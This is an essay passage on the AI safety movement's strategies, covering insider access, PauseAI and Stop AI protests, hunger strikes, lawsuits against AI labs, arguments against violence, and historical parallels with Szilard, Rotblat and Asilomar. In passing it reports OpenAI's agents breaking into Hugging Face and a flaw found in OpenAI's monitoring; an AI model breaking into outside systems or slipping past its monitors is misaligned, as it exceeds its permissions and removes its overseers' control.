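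His critics seem mostly right on that last point, because AI executives and investors had billions of dollars at stake and so had reason to oppose strict rules, however tactfully anyone proposed them. In a later review, another reader gave Ngo's post a score of zero, arguing that American politics will polarise almost any issue that becomes important enough. If so, tact could at most delay the resistance.

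MIRI now follows half of Ngo's advice. It argues in public, where anyone can see what it wants and reply. But it wants a highly centralised policy, in which an international body would have the power to inspect data centres and forbid research. Being open about this makes people less likely to suspect a hidden plan, but it won't reassure anyone who opposes such a body.

### Access and plain speech

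According to *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the movement had split by 2025 into two camps, people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want to race at all. The first camp needs access to the companies, and that access has sometimes been very useful. For example, METR and Redwood could not have found the flaw in OpenAI's monitoring from outside the company.

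At other times, access has achieved little. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. It dissolved the team the following May, after both leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

People who want to keep their access usually have to speak more carefully. Christiano's readers noticed this as soon as he joined OpenAI's board. Soares can call the employees' letter too weak because he needs nothing from their employers, but he also can't see their unreleased models or veto anything. Plain speech can have drawbacks too. One reader of MIRI's strategy update thought the *TIME* article had sounded unprofessional, but the Existential Risk Observatory, which had measured the article's effect on readers, said that its numbers were "actually pretty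 good".

Insiders often say that they are saving their influence for the moment when it matters most. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that an insider loses her access, because she is dismissed or the company closes her team. If speaking out becomes 10% more valuable each year, the expected value of waiting one more year is

0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88

of the value of speaking now. Waiting pays only if speaking out becomes more than 25% more valuable each year. That is possible, since a warning about a model that is about to escape would be worth far more than a general warning today. But she may not recognise the moment, and by then she may have spent years learning to see things as her colleagues do.

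She could protect herself by writing down in advance what would make her object, resign or go public, and giving a dated copy to someone outside the company. If those things happened and she kept quiet, both of them would know she had wasted her influence. She could also list the decisions she had changed and ask a former colleague which ones the company would have made anyway. An empty list might be bad luck after one year but would be hard to excuse after five.

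Before 2023, the movement as a whole would have failed this test. When Alexander asked people in AI policy what the plan was, some said they thought somebody else was working on it, and others said it might be a secret.

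## PauseAI and Stop AI: protest, civil disobedience and the question of violence

MIRI uses books, draft treaties and meetings with senators to argue for a halt. Since 2023, other people who want a halt have protested outside AI companies' offices. Their groups are small, and they agree more about the danger than about whether to break the law.

### What each group wants

PauseAI, a confederation of campaign groups in 17 countries, holds lawful demonstrations and does not allow civil disobedience. Guido Reichstadter, who had earlier protested about climate change and abortion rights, met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI, and both wanted to go further. This led to a new group, Stop AI, whose members chain office doors shut, sit in front of entrances and accept arrest (Morgan, 2026). Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on AI that can match people at most mental tasks.

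Pull the Plug, a British group of about 300 people that was launched in January 2026, interrupts industry dinners and conferences. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that the organisers say an anonymous donor who works in the AI industry supports the group.

Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, demands only that the head of every major laboratory publicly promise to pause frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same" (quoted in Financial Express, *Stop AI Race*, 2026). A company that made this promise would not have to pause unless all its major rivals did too. Executives who defend building AI on the grounds that their rivals will build it anyway should therefore be glad to make the promise, and if they refuse, they need another reason for building AI.

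But an executive who never intends to stop can also make this promise at little risk, since he can expect that some laboratory will always carry on. The promise would be better evidence of sincerity if the company also paid for ways to check that everyone had stopped.

### Protests since February 2025

On February 22, 2025, Stop AI blocked the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Police arrested three people, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

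Reichstadter, then 45, left Stop AI that August amid internal disputes. On September 1 he set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's offices and began a hunger strike. Thubron (2025) reported in *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* that he delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei to stop developing the technology and do everything he could to end the race. Trazzi began his own strike outside Google DeepMind in London a few days later, with a much smaller demand. He wanted Demis Hassabis to say that DeepMind would release no more frontier models if the other laboratories also stopped. Trazzi told Dazed he had looked for something Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks.

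Trazzi gave up after about a week, when he fainted and two doctors told him to eat. A third man, Denys Sheremet, continued in London, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025). Reichstadter lasted 30 days. He later said his "body was beginning to shut down", Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported.

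In March 2026, nearly 200 people marched with Stop the AI Race from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI. Futurism reported that Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. By then his demand covered development as well as release, a sensible change because much of the danger comes before a model is released. About 400 people joined his next march, on July 11. On August 10, thirteen students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before being removed (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

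PauseAI protested in Paris, London and Berlin in response to Coxon's resignation in September. On September 17 dozens of people marched past OpenAI and Anthropic to San Francisco's City Hall. They asked the mayor to declare a local AI emergency and called on the companies' staff to quit (Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*). At a nationwide protest in October, demonstrators called for a freeze on rapid AI development, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

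Two groups came to Anthropic's headquarters on November 19, the day its shares were listed. Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo joined the first group's rally for a ban on recursive self-improvement. At noon, members of Stop AI sat down in front of the entrance. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reported that police arrested four of them at the building owner's request and issued citations. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* put the crowd at more than 100. *The Guardian* had counted about three dozen people by 11 o'clock, and about 30 at a separate protest in New York, according to UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*. Both San Francisco figures may be right, since *The Guardian*'s count predates the blockade.

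Four days later Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike at the same address. He wants Anthropic to stop recursive self-improvement, spend all its money on lobbying for a treaty between two countries, and warn its users directly about the product. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* quoted him as saying that it would be bad press for the company if he had to continue for more than 40 days. By the third day another protester had joined Callender, who was still there on December 2.

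These numbers are small for a cause that concerns everyone. More than twice as many laboratory employees signed the July letter as people joined Trazzi's largest march.

### What the companies said

Morgan reports that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded to the 2025 hunger strikes. Trazzi believed that a close colleague had passed his letter to Hassabis. In January 2026 a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause, and he answered, "I think so." Stop the AI Race quotes this answer on its website. It is the closest to agreement that the group has reported, but it did not commit DeepMind to anything.

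By October, Altman, Amodei and Musk had all said they supported an industry-wide slowdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The protesters had been asking for something like this for a year. During that year, however, OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, more than a thousand laboratory employees had signed a letter, and Coxon had resigned. Each of these events probably influenced the executives more than the 400 protesters did.

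PauseAI's recruitment fits that guess. Its volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. One researcher who resigned seems to have brought in more people than any march. Still, frightened people needed a group to join, and PauseAI provided one. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* worried that the organisation had money only until October.

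### Taking the companies to court

On November 12, 2026, four non-profits (the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX Super Intelligence in San Francisco Superior Court. They want an immediate order forbidding each company to develop or deploy anything more capable than its best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

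They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond (Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). An early dispute may be over whether these plaintiffs can sue at all, because since 2004 private parties have been able to use this law only if they themselves lost money or property.

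Much of the complaint consists of the executives' own words, including Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would most likely end the world and the 25% chance of disaster that Amodei gave in 2025. The plaintiffs also cite a securities filing in which Anthropic said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If the companies tell the judge that the danger is real, they help the plaintiffs, and if they say their leaders exaggerated, they confirm what cynics have said for years. They could avoid both problems by arguing that the warnings were about future systems and that each company will have adequate safeguards by then.

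The order would bind five rivals at once, so none could complain that another of them was free to overtake it, but it would not bind Chinese companies.

Some state governments now seek similar restrictions. In September Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight states sued OpenAI and asked, among other things, for an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they share human values. Neither request is as broad as the permanent ban Stop AI wants, but either would have been hard to imagine from an attorney general a year earlier.

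### What the public thinks

Dislike of AI is widespread. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which American voters viewed AI even less favourably, on balance, than Immigration and Customs Enforcement. But in a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Neither result measures approval of blockades or hunger strikes.

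Given these rankings, protest organisers can attract bigger crowds by talking about jobs, surveillance and data centres, but they may end up with a movement that has little interest in extinction. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears this outcome and thinks the safety movement's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. The New York protest on November 19 gives his fear some support. Its banners opposed immigration enforcement, war and "tech oligarchs", and participants also complained about surveillance cameras. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First disagrees, arguing that Congress will deal with AI one way or another and that the law will reflect the views of the people who turned up.

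Stop AI has moved somewhat closer to McCoy's position. In autumn 2025 its members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who thinks that people who get too scared tend to shut down. The group began to talk about more than extinction.

### Why so few people go further

*From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026), published in the San Francisco newspaper *Mission Local*, describes a gap between safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures. The gap does exist, since a few dozen people protesting on a pavement looks like a feeble response if AI may kill everyone within ten years.

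The simplest explanation is that they doubt protest works. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that people in the field rarely act without "absolute concrete proof" that what they do will work. Their doubt is understandable, since Reichstadter went 30 days without food and got no reply. David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports direct action, questioned how much the November protests would influence Anthropic's employees. But nobody can prove that a new tactic works before trying it, and the same people have spent years on alignment research without proof that it will work in time.

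Another explanation is that the people who have gone furthest have often had less to lose professionally than a mid-career researcher. Callender is 22, and Wynd Kaufmyn, who helped block OpenAI's door in February 2025, is a 69-year-old retired teacher. Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. She argued necessity, a defence which in California requires, among other things, that the defendant faced an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative and reasonably believed the act would prevent a greater harm. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her. In June 2026 the jury convicted her of trespass, unlawful assembly and other misdemeanours, and on August 14 she began a seven-day jail term, IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* reported.

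Jurors did not have to explain which part of the defence failed. Russell could tell them about the danger, but it is much harder to argue that padlocking one company's door would reduce it. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict reinforced that protesters cannot endanger public safety for their cause, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*.

A week in jail is a small sacrifice for someone who expects the world to end. A criminal record could do a researcher far more harm, especially if she needs a visa or hopes to advise a government. Even so, the penalties have been too mild to explain on their own why so few people take part.

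Many safety advocates are also close to the people they would be blockading. In October, Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) described a picnic in a park between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. The organiser chose the spot hoping that people from the two companies might meet there and work out a deal. That approach would be hard to combine with blockading their offices. In a survey of AI safety experts, Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, described how this closeness might look from outside. If people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, he said, you might think something was going wrong.

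Other advocates fear discrediting the cause. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement but parted with him little more than two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. The Center depends on professors' signatures and could hardly have kept him in that job. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

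The last explanation is that people believe less than they say. We can roughly test this by looking at sacrifices other than protest, because people who merely distrust protest should still make them, while people whose belief is weak should not. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth when he left OpenAI, and on November 19 he spoke at the lawful rally. Matthew Khoriaty, who was at the picnic, had turned down a job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for a safety fellowship at about a third of that. Weak belief is a poor explanation for these two, but it may be a good one for people who put their p(doom) on social media and change nothing else in their lives.

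Callender, for his part, told Marketplace that he now crosses the road in front of moving cars. He said that saving ten seconds was worth a 1 in 100 million chance of being hit, but would not be if he had a lot more time left. His arithmetic is right. Treating being hit as fatal, he breaks even when his remaining life is

10 seconds × 100,000,000 = 1,000,000,000 seconds ≈ 32 years

A healthy man of 22 would normally expect to live more than 50 more years, so he should wait for the cars. Someone who expects fewer than 32 should cross. The habit is alarming, but it follows from his beliefs.

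His hunger strike is harder to assess. For someone who weighs outcomes, even a serious danger to one life would be worth accepting for a minute reduction in a risk to 8 billion. That reasoning could justify almost any sacrifice, which is a good reason to distrust it. The strike's value also depends on whether it makes a halt more likely, and it could make one less likely if it made the movement look unstable. Some safety advocates argued in 2025 that their community should presume that anyone risking his life for the cause had miscalculated. Others replied that nobody had strong evidence that hunger strikes are useless. Both points seem fair, and the first is a good reason for friends to persuade a striker to stop early.

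### Would a sincere believer turn to violence?

The readers Goedecke described went further and said that anyone who believed in AI doom would be bombing data centres. The October 2025 poll makes this hard to accept. If 53% of American adults think AI is at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, that is around 140 million people, and almost none have attacked anyone. Perhaps many don't hold the belief strongly. But people have believed for decades that nuclear weapons or climate change might end civilisation, and hardly any of them have bombed anything.

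In the early morning of April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, he had written about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. Within 48 hours police arrested two other people over shots fired at the house and released them pending investigation. They reportedly had no connection with the 20-year-old.

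PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Stop AI breaks the law but also rejects violence, and states on its website that "non-violent resistance is the only answer".

Stop AI had already faced the problem among its own members. In November 2025 Kirchner, its co-founder, stormed out, apparently because he thought the group was abandoning its radical message under Hall. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its offices that month over a purported threat. San Francisco police warned that Kirchner was a potentially violent threat to the company, and he disappeared. Gazetteer SF reported in June 2026 that nobody in Stop AI had seen him since. At a livestreamed press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn asked him to get in touch. Despite the police warning, he may never have intended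 to hurt anyone.

Most people who fear AI also think it is wrong to kill or injure people, whatever the expected benefits. The bombing argument works only against people who don't believe this, and they are rare even among those who talk about expected value.

Even someone who judged acts only by their consequences would have strong reasons against violence. Violence would not remove the danger, because several American and Chinese companies are training advanced models. A company also does not depend on one person. Within days of OpenAI's board dismissing Altman in 2023, most of his staff were ready to continue the same work at Microsoft.

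Violence would also drive away the people whose help a halt requires. Governments would have to sign MIRI's treaty. The July letter depended on employees signing alongside the movement's campaigners, and fewer will do so if they fear being attacked at work. Violence would give companies a reason to exclude outside assessors, and give police a reason to watch lawful groups like PauseAI.

Many social media users celebrated the April attack on Altman's house, some under their full names. But people who enjoy seeing a billionaire attacked do not necessarily support a limit on training runs. A politician who wanted to vote for such a limit would now have to explain that he was not giving in to arsonists.

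The last reply concerns who would end up acting. In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each member of a group can take some action alone, and all of them want a good outcome but judge the action differently. The decision then falls to whoever has the most favourable view of the action, and that person is the most likely to be overestimating its value.

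Suppose that an attack would in fact do harm, and that each person who considers it has an independent 2% chance of mistakenly concluding that it would help. In a group of 10, the chance that at least one person makes this mistake is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

If each member has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one will do so is 87% in a group of 100, even if its members are as sensible as those of a smaller group. If each person acted only after two others had independently reached the same conclusion, the chance that any given three would all be wrong would be 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or less than 1 in 100,000. In practice, people who read the same forums share many of the same mistakes, so agreement among friends offers much less protection than that figure suggests.

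Thousands of people who fear an AI catastrophe have considered whether violence would help, and nearly all of them decided against it. Someone who thinks it would help should therefore take their disagreement as evidence that he is wrong.

The curse is a weaker objection to a hunger strike, where the striker bears most of the harm and other campaigners can say they disagree. It is also a reason not to read Yudkowsky's *TIME* article as permission for private attacks. His call for air strikes may be reckless, but the strikes were meant to enforce a ban that would apply to every laboratory and that many governments would first have to agree to.

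The same reasoning also counts against the companies. Anyone with enough money and talent can decide alone to train a more powerful model and expose everyone to the result. If cautious people hold back, whoever goes ahead will tend to be the person who thinks the danger is lowest. Altman, Musk and Amodei each decided that the world would be safer if he built powerful AI too.

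## Nuclear physicists and molecular biologists who warned about their own work

In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany six years earlier, tried to stop other physicists from publishing what someone would need to know to build an atomic bomb. When that failed, he urged the United States to build the bomb before Germany did. In 1945, with the bomb almost ready, he petitioned the president not to drop it on Japan. Each step made sense given what he then knew about Germany, though he may appear to have changed sides twice.

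### Keeping fission secret

In 1933 Szilard realised that if a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, and each of those did the same, the chain reaction would release enormous energy. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, although he knew of no substance that would react this way. Katja Grace later studied his career for MIRI to see whether it held lessons for people worried about AI. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told her there had been no good reason in 1934 to think the idea would work (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*).

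In the winter of 1938–39, scientists in Germany, Denmark and Sweden found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, recounts that Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission quiet, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the danger was real.

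In March 1939, experiments at Columbia showed that splitting uranium did release neutrons, and Hitler's troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi agreed to delay publishing his papers if most of his colleagues wanted to. Szilard and his friends soon had promises of support from two prominent British physicists, a laboratory in Washington and Niels Bohr, though Bohr doubted that secrecy would work.

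Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join a pact to withhold results. They disliked secrecy, thought a bomb was many years away, and needed to publish first to win money for research on nuclear power. They had also read a press release that wrongly suggested an American laboratory had already announced their discovery. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr. In April they published an estimate of the number of neutrons released in each fission, and within weeks German scientists had written to two government departments about uranium.

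A second attempt to keep fission research secret worked better. In 1940, as France collapsed, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. Fermi had already reluctantly agreed to withhold a measurement showing that carbon could be used in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's study, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project. They may not have mattered much, because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

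### Racing an opponent who had stopped

Szilard helped write Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, dated August 2, 1939. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* repeats the usual story that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein told Grace that it made very little difference. The letter led to a small committee that paid for experiments, but by 1941 American officials thought an atomic bomb was probably too difficult to build during the war. A British report then convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, that they were wrong. If Wellerstein is right, Szilard bears less responsibility for the bomb than people often suppose, and the letter is a poor model for anyone hoping to influence a government by writing to its leader.

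In 1942 Germany decided not to attempt a bomb project on the scale of the American one. *Are you really in a race?* argues that Szilard's race was therefore a mistake that mainly sped up a dangerous technology. But Szilard could not have known in 1939 what Germany would decide. Suppose a bomb in Hitler's hands alone would have been ten times as bad as starting a nuclear arms race a few years early. Building one to deter him then makes sense if the chance of a German bomb is above 10%. In 1939 someone could reasonably have put that chance at 30%, but by the end of 1944, with Germany losing and its bomb project abandoned, even 1% would have been high. On these assumptions, a physicist whose values never changed should have joined the project and left once the chance fell below 10%.

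### Why Rotblat left and his colleagues stayed

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist working in Liverpool when Germany invaded Poland in 1939 and cut him off from his wife, whom the Nazis later murdered. That November he proposed research into whether an atomic bomb was possible. *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005) quotes him as saying he meant the Allies only to threaten retaliation with the bomb, never to use it, even against Germany.

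Joseph Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, in early 1944. In his 1985 article *Leaving the bomb project*, excerpted online as *Rotblat Account*, he recalled a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat was shocked, because the Soviets were allies and thousands of them were dying every day. He had already begun to doubt that Germany could keep up, but he worked on in case the Germans found a shortcut, according to the biography *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

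Joseph Rotblat was the only wartime scientist at Los Alamos to leave for moral reasons, according to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, an American government history. A few others had refused to join the Manhattan Project, including Lise Meitner, one of the discoverers of fission.

Rotblat's colleagues most often told him they stayed out of curiosity, to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought the silent majority had no moral scruples and were happy to let other people decide what to do with the bomb, though this was partly a guess. He gathered these reasons from conversations before he resigned and long afterwards, because security officers forbade him to discuss his decision at the time.

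Saving American lives was a serious reason to stay, and someone who weighed outcomes could have accepted it. But it was a new reason, and many of the scientists seem to have adopted it without asking whether they would have joined a weapons project for that purpose. Richard Feynman told the BBC that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) also quotes a March 1945 note by Groves, which records that he and the undersecretary of war had agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but "would not remove the necessity for going ahead". Scientists who had joined only to beat Germany were working for people who had never limited the project to that goal.

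In *Remembering Joseph Rotblat born on this day in 1908*, Lizka suggests that Rotblat could leave because he had worked out his reasons before he joined and was less absorbed in laboratory life than most. She recommends deciding at the start of a project what would make you quit. One man's case can't prove that this works, and Rotblat wrote forty years later that he could not guarantee he would act differently in another war.

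Rotblat's departure changed almost nothing at the time, because the project could easily manage without him. Security officers, who had compiled a false dossier accusing him of spying, made him say that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, so he could not warn anyone by resigning, as Coxon did.

### The Franck Report

Scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory had finished most of their urgent work, so they had more time to think about what would come next. In June 1945 a committee led by James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, wrote to the secretary of war. Szilard was a member. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that other countries could overcome America's head start in three or four years. It proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations, because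 a surprise attack on Japan might destroy any chance of an agreement to control such weapons.

They also addressed readers who thought no agreement was possible. If an arms race was inevitable, they wrote, America should delay it as long as it could, and using the bomb would start it at once. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. This fits their forecast, though Soviet spies had also been reporting from inside the Manhattan Project before the bombing.

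Franck took the report to Washington himself, but an aide falsely told him that the secretary, Henry Stimson, was out of town (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report*, 2017). Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, added a covering note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would save, although Franck and his colleagues had discussed them and argued that the loss of trust might matter more. A few days later Compton, Fermi, Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence advised the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". So the scientists who did have influence in 1945 disagreed with Franck.

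Szilard then petitioned the president to rule out using the bomb in the war, and collected 59 signatures in Chicago. He softened the petition to attract more signers, according to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*. The final text, Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), allowed the bomb's use if Japan had been told the surrender terms in detail and refused them. It had 70 signatures, only 11 more than the first version. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before Hiroshima.

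Langosco's *Linkpost* (2022) reviews a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis on why these scientists failed. Langosco accepts that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they work in, but is not fully convinced by the stronger claim that only decision-makers can reliably affect decisions.

### After Hiroshima

Events over the next year support Langosco's doubts. Once the public knew about the bomb, scientists who couldn't get a meeting with Stimson in June could talk to newspapers and Congress. They campaigned against his department's bill, which they thought would give the army too much control of atomic energy, and helped to defeat it. Truman dropped the bill before the end of November 1945, according to the American Physical Society. The law that Congress passed in 1946 put a civilian commission in charge.

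The physicists most wanted international control of nuclear weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a plan. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept making bombs, and by 1960 the American arsenal contained more than 18,000.

Rotblat worked on this problem for the rest of his life. He gave up nuclear physics for medical research, and in 1957 he did most to organise a private meeting of scientists from both sides of the Cold War in Pugwash, a Canadian village. The meetings continued for decades. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, on the Nobel Prize website, credits them with "useful background roles" in preparing the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Rotblat and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

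Rubinson (2019) warns in *Pugwash literature review* that the influence of the Pugwash meetings is hard to study because they were private. Kraft (2018) thinks they probably changed the climate of opinion and may have changed policy directly. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* argues that they contributed to Soviet enthusiasm for limiting missile defences, but that the 1972 treaty on those limits probably did not depend on them. If the meetings contributed even slightly to such treaties, Rotblat achieved far more through them than by leaving Los Alamos. But few of the people he needed would have met him if he had not been a physicist who had worked on the bomb.

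### The biologists' halt

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned him to object, and Berg put off the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues found a simple way to insert foreign genes into bacteria using recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources. Many laboratories would soon be able to do the kind of experiment Berg had put off.

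In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, especially those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They said that nobody yet knew enough to rule out an epidemic, though they didn't claim that one was likely.

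The halt lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to replace the halt with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. For riskier work, researchers would use special laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines for the researchers it funded.

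The NIH then tested whether the danger was real. Its scientists put the DNA of a mouse cancer virus into *E. coli*, exposed mice to the bacteria, and reported in 1979 that the viral DNA in the bacteria was far less infectious than the virus itself. The agency had already begun to relax its guidelines, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research. Watson soon regretted signing the letter, but finding out whether the research was dangerous was well worth delaying some experiments by seven months.

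### Why it held when Szilard's pact failed

A voluntary halt is easier when few people have to agree. If each laboratory has an independent 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them do is

0.95^5 ≈ 77% for five laboratories
0.95^50 ≈ 8% for fifty

In 1974 only a few laboratories could do the experiments. But Szilard's plan had needed even fewer to cooperate, and it failed because one refused.

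Berg had advantages that Szilard lacked. He chaired a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, and his cosigners were leaders of the field, including Cohen and Boyer, who were delaying uses of their own invention. A biologist who ignored the letter risked losing public grants. The list of experiments was short and specific enough for a student to check whether her project was on it, and everyone had other work to do in the meantime. The letter proposed an international meeting early the next year, so nobody was promising to stop indefinitely.

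Money was less of a temptation at first, but within three years of the halt it had given researchers a reason to cut corners, though they mostly kept to the rules. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the halt. In 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech to make insulin in bacteria, and university teams were soon competing to do the same. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and started again. The next year a Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory because it needed the strictest level of containment to work with the human gene. Genentech avoided the restrictions on human DNA by building its gene from chemicals, and it made human insulin first.

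### Who was not at Asilomar

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the halt and to lift it. Lawyers and journalists attended the meeting, but nobody represented laboratory cleaners or people living nearby. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, put the riskier work planned at Harvard and MIT on hold for several months while a panel of residents studied it. The panel allowed the work to go ahead with slightly stricter safeguards. Its decision suggests that the scientists had less to fear from the public than many of them thought.

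The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the organisers had also narrowed the discussion to how to keep bacteria inside a laboratory, a question that biologists could answer. They left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Soviet scientists came to Asilomar while their government was secretly setting up a huge programme to develop biological weapons, partly with the new genetic methods. Such weapons were the greatest danger from the technology at the time, though discussing them openly at the meeting would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme.

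When members of Congress proposed laws on recombinant DNA in 1977, many biologists lobbied against them, and none passed. OpenAI has a similar record on regulation. The biologists had a better excuse, because evidence was growing by then that the danger was smaller than they had feared. Pachocki, however, says that the risks OpenAI faces are becoming harder to monitor.

### How far AI companies resemble them

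AI safety advocates have drawn lessons from both groups for years. Besides her work on Szilard, Grace wrote a study of the Asilomar conference for MIRI, and the Future of Life Institute held an AI conference at the same site in 2017. Ord (2022) advises reading the history of the bomb as an account of someone else's journey in a nearby land, useful as a warning of dangers but not as a map.

Employees at AI laboratories today are in much the same position as the scientists in Chicago, who understood the technology and worried about it but did not control it. Chief executives such as Amodei and Altman can order a halt at their companies, whereas Franck could truthfully say that nobody in power would see him. The executives can also find out whether they are really in a race by proposing an inspected pause to their rivals and seeing who refuses, which Szilard could not do with Hitler.

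By early 2023 OpenAI had overtaken Google, the rival Altman had founded it to beat. This was the closest OpenAI has come to the position of Los Alamos at the end of 1944, when Germany had given up its bomb project, and like Los Alamos, OpenAI kept going. Altman could reply that Google, unlike Germany, had not given up. That is a good reason to keep competing, but it would justify competing indefinitely unless he also said what would make him stop.

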